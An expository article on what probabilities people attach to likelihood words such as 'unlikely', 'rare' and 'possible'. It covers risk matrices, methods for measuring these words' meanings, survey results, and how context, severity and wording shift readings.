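# What numbers people attach to words such as "unlikely" and "rare"

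## Likelihood labels and how their meaning is measured

A likelihood label is a word or phrase that stands for a probability, such as "unlikely", "rare" or "almost certain". Doctors, weather forecasters, intelligence analysts and climate scientists use these labels to say how probable something is, often instead of numbers. Psychologists have studied such labels since the 1940s, mostly by asking people which numbers they correspond to, and the answers vary a great deal. In response, some organisations have published lexicons, which are official lists that assign a range of probabilities to each label.

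In risk assessment, the labels usually appear as the rows of a table called a risk matrix. An assessor picks a row for how likely a harm is and a column for how bad it would be, and reads the rating where they meet. The matrix below, reordered to put the least likely row first, comes from the Digital Transformation Agency's *Risk assessment for use of AI*, a page for Australian government bodies.

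| Likelihood | Insignificant | Minor | Moderate | Major | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | Low | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Unlikely | Low | Low | Medium | Medium | High |
| Possible | Low | Medium | Medium | High | High |
| Likely | Medium | Medium | Medium | High | High |
| Almost certain | Medium | Medium | High | High | High |

The agency gives no probability for any of these rows. It refers officials to the Commonwealth Risk Management Policy and their own agencies' procedures for the underlying concepts. Suppose an official thinks that a system has a 3% chance of causing a severe privacy breach in the coming year. The rating is Medium if 3% counts as "rare" and High if it counts as "unlikely". Other organisations define the two words differently. WSPS, a workplace-safety body in Ontario, uses "rare" for anything under 5% in the next year and "unlikely" for 5–20%, so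 the breach would be "rare". In Fleming College's *Risk Score = Likelihood Rating x Impact Rating*, "rare" stops at 1% and "unlikely" covers 1–30%, so the same breach would be "unlikely".

Some matrices give each likelihood label a number, which the assessor multiplies by a score for impact. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *General Aviation Policy Framework Appendix B* assigns 1 to "rare" and 5 to "almost certain", so an almost certain event scores five times as high as a rare one with the same impact. But an assessor who takes "rare" to mean 2% and "almost certain" to mean 96% believes the almost certain event is 48 times as likely.

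The Digital Transformation Agency's *Guidance for the artificial intelligence impact assessment tool* (2025) refers assessors to a table of likelihood descriptors and tells them to choose the higher rating where they are unsure or disagree. This is sensible, but it only helps with disagreements that people notice. If two assessors both write "unlikely", but one means 6% and the other means 25%, they won't notice that they disagree.

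### What a probability statement needs

Even with a number in each row, a probability statement is usable only if it names the event, the time span and, where it matters, the unit of exposure (per flight, per patient or per decision).

Budescu and Wallsten (1995), in *Processing Linguistic Probabilities*, a long review of the experimental literature, call an event precise if every possible outcome clearly either is or is not a case of it. "The noontime temperature exceeds 75°F" is precise, but "a warm noontime" is vague because people will differ over whether 68°F qualifies. They conclude that "a precise probability of a vague event is meaningless", because nobody can check, or even quite understand, a 70% chance that noon will be warm. Even nouns that seem clear may need defining. van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2019), in *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*,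 note that someone who estimates the number of tigers in India must first say what counts as a tiger. The Australian page's examples include harder cases, such as the risk that a use of AI "unfairly discriminates against individuals or communities". One wrongly refused applicant might be enough to meet that description, or it might require a pattern across thousands.

The time span matters as much. WSPS specifies the next year. Fleming College defines each label in two columns, with "rare" meaning both "within 25 years" and a less than 1% "immediate chance of occurring". An event that happens about once in 25 years has roughly a 4% chance in any one year, so the two columns are consistent only if "immediate" means the next three months or less.

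The choice of label can depend on the unit of exposure. Suppose a system makes a particular serious error in one decision out of 10,000, and an agency runs 50,000 decisions through it a year. The error is rare per decision, but the chance of at least one such error in the year is 1 − 0.9999^50,000, or about 99%, if the errors are independent. Assessors who agree on these facts could therefore defend either the "rare" row of the matrix, counting per decision, or the "almost certain" row, counting per year.

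A label can also leave out how many outcomes are possible. Teigen (2022) points out in *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* that official scales equate "even chance" with 50%, which assumes two possible outcomes. In a raffle with 200 players who hold one ticket each, every player has an even chance of winning, but that chance is 0.5%.

Finally, a speaker may be more or less sure of the probability itself. Budescu and Wallsten observe that a range such as 10–40% shows both where the probability lies and how roughly the speaker knows it, while a word leaves the listener to guess at both. But they also see advantages in words, which carry shades of meaning that intervals lack, and they note that a forecaster whose knowledge is rough would mislead people with an exact figure. They think a statement should be no more precise than the speaker's knowledge, which can be no more precise than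 the event.

### Variation within one person and between people

If a risk officer translates "unlikely" as 20% in March and 25% in June, while a colleague says 10% both times, the change in the officer's answer is variation within a person, and the gap between the officer and the colleague is variation between people. If everyone were consistent, an organisation could correct for disagreement by learning what number each person means by each word. This correction doesn't work for a writer who uses "unlikely" for 10% one day and 40% the next.

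The officer's numbers may differ because of a careless answer in June. Or "unlikely" may cover a range of probabilities for this officer, with 20% and 25% both good examples. Psychologists call this vagueness, and it would exist even if the officer gave the same number every time.

Studies appear to disagree about whether the use of a phrase varies more between people or within one person. Budescu and Wallsten cite studies of army personnel, of psychology students and staff, and of children aged 9 to 15, all of which found far more variation between people than within them. But they also describe an experiment by Budescu, Weinberg and Wallsten (1988) in which 20 people described 11 probabilities in words, six times each. Each probability was shown as the coloured share of a spinner. In about half the cases, the probabilities described by a given phrase varied more within one person than between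 people.

Much of the conflict probably comes from the difference between the tasks. Someone asked to give one number for a word can report the best example of it, and will report roughly the same number next week, while someone asked to describe a series of spinners in words will use "unlikely" wherever it fits well enough. If so, a person who repeats the same number has a stable central example in mind but may still use the word for a very wide range of probabilities.

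In 1985, Budescu and Wallsten tested whether people agree on what the labels mean and differ only in how they handle numbers. They had people rank the labels without using numbers. Some people ranked one label above another while others ranked it below, so at least part of the disagreement is about the words.

### Asking for numbers

The quickest way to measure a label is to ask people for a best estimate, the single number they give when asked what the label means. Each answer takes seconds, so a survey can collect thousands. The answers show where a group's readings centre and how much they vary, but not why they vary. Suppose 100 people give best estimates for "unlikely" that run evenly from 10% to 40%. They might all share one vague concept that covers the whole range, and each have picked a number from it, or each might have an exact number in mind and disagree with the others. The chart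 would look the same in both cases. Budescu and Wallsten raise this objection to the curves that Reagan, Mosteller and Youtz published in 1989, which pooled answers from many people. They argue that such curves describe differences between people, and that random error can explain the curves' width as easily as vagueness can.

Researchers learn more by asking each person for three numbers. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, showed 924 members of the public sentences from US intelligence reports and asked for the minimum, best and maximum probability that the writers meant to convey. They also asked 809 people from the same pool about the labels without any surrounding sentence: "To you, what does the probability phrase 'almost no chance' mean?" A reader can answer the two questions differently without contradiction, since the first is about what somebody else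 intended and the second is about the reader's own usage. Some participants gave the three numbers in an impossible order, such as a minimum above the best estimate, and the researchers had to rearrange them.

Asking each person for three numbers does show how vague a word is to that person. When Wallsten and his colleagues asked for a lower and an upper limit in 1986, the median range was about 10 percentage points for "almost certain" and more than 50 for "possible", according to Budescu and Wallsten. It is less clear what the limits mean, because people may set them by different standards. One person may give the last number for which "unlikely" is a good description, and another the last number for which it is barely tolerable. They will then report different ranges even if they understand the word in exactly the same way. Budescu and Wallsten suspected that instructions and payoffs would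 affect where people set their limits, but knew of no experiment that had tested this. They also note that few people give a range when it is optional.

### Choosing a label for a number

Researchers can also show people a probability and ask for a word or phrase to describe it. This is closer to what the writer of a risk report does, whereas giving a best estimate for a word is closer to what the reader does. The method also reveals which phrases people choose on their own, which a fixed list of labels cannot do. In the 1988 experiment, 20 people came up with 111 different phrases for 11 probabilities.

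The experiment also records the range over which a person uses a label, which may be narrower than the range over which they would accept it. Someone who always calls 30% "fairly unlikely" may also accept "unlikely" from a colleague, but the experiment would record only the phrase they prefer. Offering a short list of labels changes the result again, because each label then has to cover a wider range of probabilities.

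### The membership function

In *Measuring the Vague Meanings of Probability Terms*, Wallsten, Budescu and colleagues (1986) proposed a fuller description of a label's meaning, called a membership function. This curve shows how well each probability from 0 to 100% fits the label, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly).

The simplest version needs only the three numbers from the previous method. Take a person for whom "unlikely" has a minimum of 10%, a best estimate of 20% and a maximum of 40%. Set the curve to 0 at 10%, to 1 at 20% and to 0 again at 40%, and join the points with straight lines. Writing *p* for the probability in per cent, the curve is:

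- (*p* − 10) / 10 for *p* between 10 and 20
- (40 − *p*) / 20 for *p* between 20 and 40
- 0 everywhere else

At 30% the value is (40 − 30) / 20 = 0.5, so 30% is a middling example of "unlikely" for this person. The value at 15% is also 0.5. If we count only probabilities with a value of at least 0.5, "unlikely" runs from 15% to 30%. A stricter threshold would narrow that range.

The 0.5 measures how well 30% fits the word, not the chance that the word means 30% or the share of readers who accept it. Budescu and Wallsten stress that the curve is not a probability distribution, so the area beneath it need not equal 1. They also show how to reduce the curve to a single number. One option is the peak, here 20%. Another is the average of all probabilities weighted by how well they fit, which for this triangle is (10 + 20 + 40) / 3, or about 23%. The average is higher than the peak because the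 curve has a longer tail on the right.

The triangle is convenient, but its straight sides are an assumption. The zeros at its ends are also doubtful, because someone who names 10% as the lowest value of "unlikely" presumably thinks that 10% still qualifies, at least a little.

Measuring the curve properly takes more work. Rapoport, Wallsten and Cox (1987), in *Direct and Indirect Scaling of Membership Functions of Probability Phrases*, put 20 graduate students through a practice session and two sessions of measurement. Probabilities appeared as spinners with a red and a yellow sector, so that no one had to think in numbers. For "unlikely" there were six spinners, with yellow sectors from 5% to 50%. The students judged them in several ways:

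1. In direct rating, a student saw the label and one spinner, and moved an arrow along a line to show how well the label described the chance of landing on yellow.
2. In pair comparison, the student saw the label above two spinners and moved the arrow towards the one that it described better, and further for a bigger difference. Six spinners make 15 pairs. The researchers turned each arrow position into a score, averaged each spinner's scores, and rescaled the results so that the best-fitting spinner had the value 1.
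3. As a check, the student ranked all six spinners from best to worst fit.

The curves were stable. Each student's values correlated at 0.86 on average from one session to the next, both for direct rating and for the better of two ways of scoring the pairs. About 90% of the curves had a sensible shape, either a single peak or a steady rise or fall. But the two methods often gave curves of different widths. Direct rating gave the vaguer curve in 52 of 100 cases, pair comparison did in about a dozen, and the rest showed no clear difference. Pair comparison agreed somewhat better with the rankings (0.88 against 0.82), which is a reason to trust its narrower curves. The difference in width also means that some of the vagueness in any such study comes from how the question is asked.

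The curves take more effort to collect, but they reveal differences that the shorter methods miss. In later work by Budescu and Wallsten, 67% of the curves for "unlikely" had a single peak and 25% fell steadily as the probability rose. People with a falling curve think "unlikely" fits best when the probability is close to zero, whereas most of the others think it fits poorly there and would want a stronger word. Some of the falling curves may have a peak so near zero that the experiment missed it. In the 1986 experiments, the curves also predicted which of two labels a person would prefer for a given spinner, a judgement that had not been used to draw them.

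Teigen notes that mapping a single phrase takes many responses from each participant, which makes the full procedure impractical for most surveys. Wintle and colleagues therefore used the three-number triangle, averaged all their participants' triangles at every fifth percentage point, and drew the border between neighbouring labels where their average curves crossed. This is a reasonable way to build a lexicon from readers' answers, but a risky way to describe what a word means to any one person. Rapoport and colleagues had called averaging different people's membership functions "meaningless". For example, suppose one reader accepts "unlikely" for exactly 0–20% and another for exactly 20–40%. Their average is flat at 0.5 from 0 to 40% (except at 20%, where both accept the word), which looks like one very vague word and matches neither reader.

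## How widely readings of the same word differ

In a recent online quiz, the average reading of "unlikely" was 19%, but at least one person in ten gave 5% or less and at least one in ten gave 30% or more. Adam Kucharski ran the quiz as an independent project, and its 5,174 sets of answers make up the largest open dataset on likelihood labels. Respondents compared pairs of phrases and then entered a number from 0 to 100% for each of 19 phrases, which appeared in random order (Kucharski, *CAPphrase*, 2026).

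The table below covers eleven of those phrases, with figures that Thimons (2026) computed in *Tidy Tuesday*. The standard deviation measures how far answers typically lie from the average, and the next column gives the range of the middle 80% of answers. The quiz did not include "possible", so that row comes from *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026), which takes the average from an older synthesis by Frederick Mosteller and Cleo Youtz.

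| Label | Mean (%) | Standard deviation | Middle 80% of answers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 3.9 | 6.0 | 1–10 | Thimons |
| Highly unlikely | 9.2 | 12.4 | 1–20 | Thimons |
| Improbable | 13.4 | 11.6 | 1–30 | Thimons |
| Unlikely | 19.0 | 11.3 | 5–30 | Thimons |
| Possible | about 37 | not given | clusters near 0 and near 50 | Petridis and colleagues |
| Might happen | 40.0 | 17.7 | 15–60 | Thimons |
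| About even | 50.0 | 3.7 | 50–50 | Thimons |
| Realistic possibility | 57.0 | 20.5 | 25–80 | Thimons |
| Probable | 71.4 | 12.0 | 60–85 | Thimons |
| Likely | 72.6 | 10.3 | 60–85 | Thimons |
| Highly likely | 85.3 | 10.9 | 75–95 | Thimons |
| Almost certain | 94.0 | 5.8 | 90–99 | Thimons |

The middle 80% of answers is a better measure of spread here than the standard deviation, which a few extreme answers can inflate. "Highly unlikely" has a larger standard deviation than "unlikely" but a narrower middle 80%, probably because some people misread it as "highly likely". Kucharski's analysis drops extreme answers for this reason, while Thimons kept them all.

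The respondents were volunteers, mostly from the UK and the US, and many were highly educated, so the general public may well disagree more than they do about what these words mean. Kucharski reports in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this* that more than half of the answers were multiples of ten and almost a third ended in five.

Smaller and older surveys give similar averages. In Lichtenstein and Newman's *Empirical Scaling of Common Numerical Probabilities Verbal Phrases* (1967), 188 people put numbers on 41 words and phrases. Their average for "likely" was 72%, according to *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026), which collects results from several early studies. The quiz average for the same word, nearly 60 years later, was 73%.

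The spread of answers has varied more between surveys than the average has, so two groups can agree on the average while one contains far more disagreement. In Beyth-Marom's 1982 study, the middle half of the answers for "likely" ran from 55% to 85%. A University of Illinois page reports a 2019 survey of 123 people, mostly undergraduates, that used phrases from an old survey of NATO officers. There the middle half ran only from 65% to 75%. Collins's *Words of estimative probability* describes a survey of 1,700 people in which nine-tenths of the answers fell between 55% and 90%.

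### The order of the labels

*Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions* (Mosteller and Youtz, 1990) compiled the average numbers people gave for 52 expressions across 20 studies. The participants were mainly students, physicians, other medical workers and science writers. The studies differed in their questions, instructions and contexts, but the averages for most expressions varied only modestly from study to study.

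A later meta-analysis seems to contradict this. In *The Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities*, Vogel, Appelbaum and colleagues (2022) found 21 usable articles, published between 1967 and 2018, and analysed the 35 labels that at least four of them had measured. For 29 labels, the averages differed between studies by more than chance could explain. The other six, which include "remote" and "reasonably certain", were each measured in only four studies, so the test had little power to detect differences.

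The average reading of a word can differ between two studies by more than chance would explain, even when that gap is small compared with the differences between individual readers. Suppose individual answers for "likely" have a standard deviation of 10 points. The average of 100 people then has a margin of error of about 2 points, so chance is a poor explanation for a 6-point gap between two studies of that size. But two individual readers would often differ by more than 6 points.

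People agree more on the order of the labels than on the numbers. Vogel and colleagues describe a study in which British, Greek and Malaysian samples ranked 23 labels in much the same order but gave them considerably different numbers. Kong, Barnett and colleagues (1986), in *How Medical Professionals Evaluate Expressions of Probability*, compared seven of their averages with those from an earlier study and found the same pattern.

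Dhami and Wallsten (2005) found that when people chose their own phrases for probabilities, their vocabularies differed greatly, but phrases at the same rank in two people's lists had similar meanings. If one doctor's third-lowest phrase is "doubtful" and another's is "not very likely", the two phrases probably mean about the same thing.

People don't always agree on the order of neighbouring labels. In Kucharski's quiz, nobody thought that "almost no chance" conveyed a higher probability than "will happen", but respondents split almost evenly over whether "could happen" was higher than "might happen". This fits Budescu and Wallsten's earlier finding that people don't all rank a set of labels in the same order. The stable order is based on averages across people, and it holds for individuals mainly when the labels are far apart.

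Readers who know only how the words rank can sort risks from least to most likely, but they can't tell whether a particular risk exceeds 10%.

### The two meanings of "possible"

Mosteller and Youtz singled out "possible" because it had distinctly different meanings for different people. According to Petridis and colleagues, some respondents put it near zero and others near 50%.

"Possible" has at least two reasonable readings. Anything that isn't impossible is possible, so a 1% risk qualifies. But people also say "it's possible" when they have no idea whether something will happen. The average reading of about 37% describes neither group. If everyone read the word as either 5% or 50%, that average would mean that about three in ten people chose 5% and seven in ten chose 50%.

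Many risk matrices use "possible" for their middle row. The Australian matrix places it between "unlikely" and "likely", which discourages assessors from reading it as near zero. Readers of a report don't have that scale to guide them. If a safety review says only that a data leak is "possible", one reader will conclude that the reviewers couldn't rule it out, and another that it is about as likely as not.

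Adding an adjective to "possibility" raises the average answer, but people still disagree. "Realistic possibility" had the widest spread of any phrase in the quiz, with the middle 80% of answers running from 25% to 80%. The average was 57%, although British intelligence guidance defines the phrase as 40–50%. The survey Collins describes found a similar spread for "real possibility", with nine-tenths of answers between 20% and 80%.

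### Opposite labels that don't add up to 100

People usually place "unlikely" further below 50% than they place "likely" above it. If "likely" means 70%, for example, "unlikely" usually means less than 30%. Petridis and colleagues calculate that the averages for "likely" and "unlikely" in the Mosteller and Youtz data add up to 85, which is 15 points short of 100. "Probable" and "improbable" fall 16 points short, and "very likely" and "very unlikely" fall 7 points short.

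Reagan, Mosteller and Youtz (1989), in *Quantitative Meanings of Verbal Probability Expressions*, found that positive labels generally lie closer to 50% than their negatives do, except for phrases built on the word "chance". YouGov's poll *How likely is likely?* suggests the same pattern. Half of the respondents described an event with a 50% chance as "likely", but only 17% called it "unlikely", so for many people "likely" begins at 50% and "unlikely" begins some way below that.

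Mosteller and Youtz propose that adding "very" or a negative prefix to a word roughly halves its distance to the end of the scale. If "likely" means 70%, it lies 30 points from 100%, so "unlikely" should lie 15 points from 0%. The two add up to 85%, as they do in the data.

The rule also fits numbers from other studies well. Lichtenstein and Newman's participants put "quite likely" at 79%, which is 21 points from the top, so the rule predicts half that, 10.5%, for "quite unlikely". The actual average was 11%. In Kucharski's quiz, the rule predicts 14.3% for "improbable", and the actual figure was 13.4%. If "highly" works like "very", the rule predicts 86% for "highly likely" and 9.5% for "highly unlikely", both within about a point of the quiz averages. It fails for "unlikely" on its own, where it predicts 14% and the quiz average was 19%.

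A writer can therefore change the number readers take away without changing the claim. On average, the quiz respondents would give a project described as "unlikely to succeed" a 19% chance of success. They would give one described as "likely to fail" a 73% chance of failure, and so a 27% chance of success. This assumes that they read the labels the same way in a sentence as in a list, and negative wording can have further effects in a sentence.

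### The ends of the scale

People tend to read words for extreme probabilities as closer to 50% than the writer intended. Vogel and colleagues' pooled averages are 7% for "impossible" and 95% for "definite". Hancock and Volante, in *Quantifying the qualities of language*, also report "scale compression" in people's average estimates.

These averages probably exaggerate the effect. Nobody can answer below 0%, so mistakes can only raise the average for "impossible". If 95 people answer 0% and five misread the word and answer 100%, the average is 5%, although none of them thinks "impossible" means 5%. The 7% is also a rough estimate from five studies. Its standard error is 3.6 points, so the true average could plausibly be anywhere from about 0 to 14%. Mosteller and Youtz put "impossible" at 1%.

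The median, the middle answer when all the answers are in order, is less sensitive to such slips than the mean. In the quiz, the median for "will happen" was 100% and the mean was 97.6%. For "highly unlikely", the median was 5% and the mean was 9.2%.

But some of the regression remains after this correction. A label such as "highly unlikely" covers a range of probabilities, and a reader who doesn't know which one the writer means will tend to pick a typical one. This hardly matters if the writer means 5%, but if the writer means 1%, at least half of the quiz respondents would take the probability to be at least five times as high. The difference between 1% and 5% is only 4 percentage points, but for a harm that could kill thousands of people, it multiplies the expected number of deaths by five.

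### Do experts agree more?

Kong and colleagues asked physicians, medical students and other medical professionals how probable a symptom was when a doctor described it with each of 12 expressions. The three groups' medians were almost the same, so medical training apparently hadn't changed the typical reading. However, medians don't measure how much the physicians agreed with one another.

For *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale* (2025), Ebert, Miller and colleagues surveyed 19 of the 24 active forecasters at the Scottish Avalanche Information Service, all with at least five years' experience. They also surveyed skiers, climbers and other people who read the service's forecasts, and obtained 335 usable answers for each label.

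The forecasters said how many slopes out of 100 would avalanche if triggering was "possible", "likely" or "very likely". The researchers randomly assigned each end user one of three answer formats: a number of slopes out of 100, a percentage chance, or a degree of certainty from 0 to 100.

| Label | Forecasters' mean | Forecasters' lowest and highest answers | End users' mean, same question | End users' mean, all formats |
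|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible | 22.8 | 2–50 | 27.6 | 35.4 |
| Likely | 47.6 | 8–64 | 49.8 | 59.4 |
| Very likely | 71.8 | 28–90 | 71.5 | 79.4 |

Ten of the 19 forecasters read "likely" as 50% or less, and one put it at 8 slopes in 100. The end users varied even more, with readings of "likely" and "very likely" ranging from below 10% to 100%.

The low averages may have little to do with avalanche expertise. Among end users who answered the question about 100 slopes, 54% also put "likely" at 50% or less, compared with 16–18% in the other two formats. The forecasters saw only the slopes question, so we can't tell how they would have answered in percentages. End users' answers for "likely" and "very likely" also varied more on the slopes question, so the format may account for some of the forecasters' disagreement. Still, all 19 forecasters answered the same question about words in their own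 bulletins, and their readings of "likely" were up to 56 points apart.

The forecaster who answered 8 may have been the best informed. The official description of the "high" danger level, the fourth of five, says that triggering an avalanche is "likely", but Ebert and colleagues cite an estimate that the real chance of triggering one on a slope at that level is at most about 10%. Knowing this could widen the disagreement, because one forecaster might answer 8 based on how often slopes slide when the bulletin says "likely", while a colleague answers 60 based on what the word means in ordinary English.

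The survey also asked about the danger levels themselves. From lowest to highest, the forecasters thought on average that 3, 17, 42, 64 and 82 slopes in 100 would avalanche if someone crossed them. The end users' averages, across formats, were 9, 24, 46, 66 and 84. Ebert and colleagues cite an estimate that puts the upper limit for the middle level at about 1%, so both groups' averages are probably far too high. The forecasters' answers also don't fit together well, since they gave 64 for the "high" level but 48 for "likely", the word used in that level's official description.

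Nineteen people is a small sample, and they weren't told how large an avalanche had to be to count. The authors doubt that size mattered much, because large avalanches are very rare in Scotland. Still, the results don't suggest that professional experience alone leads people to read a word the same way.

### Why people don't notice

People who use these labels know that others may read them differently, but they underestimate by how much. In 1988, Brun and Teigen asked doctors to give each of 14 phrases a range wide enough to include 90% of other doctors' readings. On average, the ranges included less than 65% of those readings. Amer, Hackenbrack and Nelson gave auditors a similar task with 23 phrases in 1994, and the auditors' ranges included only 56%.

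In 1985, Budescu and Wallsten called the result the "illusion of communication". Ebert and colleagues use the phrase for what may happen when avalanche forecasters prepare a bulletin together. Suppose one forecaster proposes "likely", meaning 60%, and another agrees but takes it to mean 20%. Neither has any reason to ask for a number, because they appear to agree. What happens the next day won't reveal the difference either, because a single slope could slide or not slide under either estimate.

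### The case for a shared scale

Mosteller and Youtz concluded from their 20 studies that if different populations give most labels similar averages, an organisation can attach official numbers to the labels without departing far from ordinary usage. They also reviewed evidence that meanings had been stable over 20 years and that translation into other languages had only mild effects. Vogel and colleagues also see a consensus on their 35 labels, despite the differences between their studies. But eleven of their samples consisted of students and only one of patients, so the consensus may not extend to patients, who most need to understand a doctor's wording.

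Newer evidence suggests that average readings differ little between groups. Kucharski estimates that Americans give numbers about 1.03 times as high as British respondents do for the same phrase, which would turn 20% into 20.6%. Differences between age groups were about as small. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, built a lexicon from the answers of American readers. They tested it on British and Australian samples and found it more effective than the one used by the UN climate panel.

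So a shared scale looks feasible, since one set of ranges can suit the average reader in several countries, but individual readers differ much more than these averages do. If answers followed a bell curve, two people picked at random from Kucharski's quiz would differ by about 13 percentage points over "unlikely", about 20 times the gap between the average American and the average Briton. Defining "unlikely" as 10–30% would match the middle half of the answers in the Illinois survey. Up to half of the respondents would still have to set aside their own reading whenever they saw the word, and they would first have to know that a definition existed.

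## Why the same word gets different numbers in different sentences

The event a word describes affects the number people attach to it. Someone who puts "likely" at 70% in a quiz that lists words on their own may take it to mean 50% in one forecast at work and 85% in another. The number can depend on how common the event is, how bad it would be, and whether the wording draws attention to the event happening or not happening. Some writers also choose a word because it is vague.

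### What the reader already believes

The base rate of an event is how often events of that kind happen. *Using Specific Language to Describe Risk and Probability* (Patt and Schrag, 2003) gives the example of malaria on a trip to Calcutta or to Honolulu. The same warning suggests a higher probability for Calcutta, because most readers believe malaria is more common there.

Wallsten, Fillenbaum and Cox (1986), in *Base rate effects on the interpretations of probability and frequency expressions*, tested whether the number people attach to a word depends on the event's base rate, or how probable it was to begin with. In one experiment, professional weather forecasters judged statements about medical situations. In the other, students judged matched forecasts that differed only in the base rate, as estimated by a separate group of people. The numbers for middling words such as "possible" and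 high words such as "usually" rose strongly with the base rate, while those for low words such as "rarely" changed much less.

The students' readings looked like some kind of average of the word's meaning and the base rate. In its simplest form, that would be:

reading = *w* × (usual meaning of the word) + (1 − *w*) × (base rate)

Here *w* is the weight that the reader puts on the word, from 0 to 1. Suppose *w* is 0.7 and "likely" usually means 70% to this reader. For an event with a base rate of 10%, the reader will take "likely" to mean 0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 10 = 52%. For an event with a base rate of 80%, the same word will mean 73%. The weaker effect on "rarely" would correspond to a *w* closer to 1. A low *w* makes sense for "possible", which fits such a wide range of probabilities that the reader needs another clue. It is less obvious why "usually" shifts more than "rarely".

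A reader who knows that people use "likely" for anything from 60% to 85% can reasonably use the base rate to guess the low end for an uncommon event. But a reading of 52% is below that whole range. A competent forecaster has already considered the base rate and must have had strong evidence to call such an uncommon event "likely", so a reader who averages the base rate with the word's usual meaning counts the base rate twice.

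Windschitl and Weber, in *The interpretation of "likely" depends on context, but "70%" is 70% — right?*, offer a different explanation for at least some of these shifts. They gave people descriptions of events with experts' forecasts and had them rate how certain each event seemed, using scales without numbers. Changing the context changed the ratings, even though the forecasts were numeric. They attribute this partly to representativeness, which is how well an event fits a person's picture of the situation. Calcutta may fit someone's picture of a place where travellers catch malaria even if that person has no idea of the infection rate. Several of their experiments indicated that representativeness can have this effect independently of people's beliefs about base rates.

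Replacing a vague word with a number removes the need to guess if readers use the base rate only to work out what the word means. But if associations affect how certain an event feels, a reader can repeat "30%" correctly and still treat it as a bigger risk in one place than in another. Wallsten and Budescu (1995), in *A review of human linguistic probability processing*, cite two studies in which numbers, too, had imprecise meanings that shifted with context. They assumed that people treat a number as fairly exact when they know it comes from extensive records rather than someone's judgement, but knew of no study that had established this.

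### How bad the outcome would be

A patient may assign different numbers to a "slight chance" of warts and a "slight chance" of skin cancer. Weber and Hilton studied medical statements like these in *Contextual Effects in the Interpretations of Probability Words* (1990) and found that people's interpretations depended on both the perceived severity of the condition and its perceived base rate. Neither factor explained the strong differences that remained between contexts. Harris and Corner also reported in 2011 that people can read the same label as more probable when the outcome is worse.

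Severity is hard to study separately from the base rate because serious conditions are often rarer. Skin cancer is worse than warts, which should raise the number people attach to a word such as "unlikely", but it is also less common, which should lower the number. If these effects cancel out, a researcher who compares only the average numbers for the two conditions will wrongly conclude that severity has no effect.

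Bonnefon and Villejoubert (2006) explain the severity effect by politeness. As Teigen describes their account, a considerate doctor softens bad news by saying that a tumour is "possibly" malignant when the doctor thinks it probably is, and keeps "probably" for cases that are nearly certain. A patient who expects this will take the word to mean a higher probability than it usually does. The difference could be large, since people read "possible" as about 37% on average and "probable" as about 71%. Teigen notes that patients often recognise such understatements, but that taking them literally can lead to misunderstandings.

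Another explanation is that readers shift their estimates to avoid the more harmful error. Suppose a reader thinks "unlikely" could mean anything from 5% to 35%, all equally plausible. If guessing too low is as bad as guessing too high, the best guess is the middle, 20%. If each point of underestimation does three times as much harm as a point of overestimation, the best guess is the value with three-quarters of the range below it, 27.5%. In general, when underestimating is *k* times as harmful, the best guess has a share *k*/(*k* + 1) of the possibilities below it. *k* might be close to 1 for a trivial outcome but much higher for a flood that readers could prepare for.

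These explanations lead to different predictions. Politeness should matter most when a speaker gives bad news to the person it affects, and little in an anonymous report about a stranger. The harm that could come from underestimating a risk should matter whenever the reader has to decide what to do, whoever wrote the sentence. There is some evidence that severity matters even when there is no need for tact. In two experiments, people rated stated odds such as 1 in 1,000 as larger when the hazard could cause a catastrophe. But the experiments tested how large a number seems, which may not be the same as which number a word brings to mind. Both explanations could also be true, in different conversations.

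Severity could also push readings down. Teigen notes that speakers sometimes need strong words to alert the public to serious hazards. A reader who thinks a writer chose a strong word for this reason will take it to mean a lower probability. Patt and Schrag concluded from an experiment with undergraduate science students that a fixed list of labels, such as the UN climate panel's, could lead readers to underestimate the probability of the most serious outcomes. So the direction of the effect may depend on whether the reader expects the writer to soften bad news or exaggerate it.

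This is a problem for risk matrices, which treat likelihood and severity as separate ratings. An assessor might call a 15% chance of a minor harm "unlikely" but, because of the seriousness of the harm, call a 15% chance of a major one "possible". In the Australian matrix, an unlikely major harm rates Medium and a possible one rates High, so severity affects the result twice, once through its own column and once through the choice of row. A later reader of the risk register can't tell whether the assessor chose "possible" because of the evidence on likelihood or because of the harm's severity. An organisation that wants extra caution about severe harms can build it openly into the matrix, as the Australian agency does by rating even a "rare" severe harm as Medium.

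### Wording that points towards the event or away from it

"There is a small chance of a flood" and "a flood is unlikely" can stand for the same probability, but the first draws attention to the flood happening and the second to it not happening. Psychologists call this directionality and test for it by asking people to finish a sentence. People usually complete "there is a chance of flood, because" with a reason for a flood, such as heavy rain, and "it is unlikely there will be a flood, because" with a reason against one. "The likelihood is low" also draws attention to the flood not happening, even though it contains no "un-" or "not".

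In 1999, Teigen and Brun showed that a phrase's directionality, meaning whether it is positive or negative, can affect advice. They used positive or negative phrases to tell people what experts thought of a treatment's chances of helping, then asked whether they would recommend it. People gave both kinds of phrase about the same numbers, but they were less willing to recommend the treatment after a negative phrase.

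This would be inconsistent if a phrase conveyed only a probability, but phrases also convey opinions about what to do. Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, found that words convey implicit recommendations more clearly than probabilities, while numbers convey probabilities more clearly than recommendations. People who advised against the treatment may therefore have understood the experts correctly. Problems arise when a writer intends no recommendation and uses "unlikely" only because an official list requires it.

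*Negations in uncertainty lexicon affect attention, decision-making and trust* (Juanchich, Shepherd and Sirota, 2020) compared the climate panel's negative labels with positive versions, such as "a small probability" for "unlikely". In two experiments with 100 people each, participants rated how well each phrase fitted with reasons for and against an event. For example, one sentence said that Anna was unlikely to pass her test because she had missed her classes, and another said it was because she had studied hard. For low probabilities, both wordings pointed towards the event not happening, but the negative wording did so more strongly. In the test scenario, there was no clear difference between the most extreme pair, "exceptionally unlikely" and "an exceptionally small probability". Perhaps people focus on the event not happening when its probability is that small, whatever the wording.

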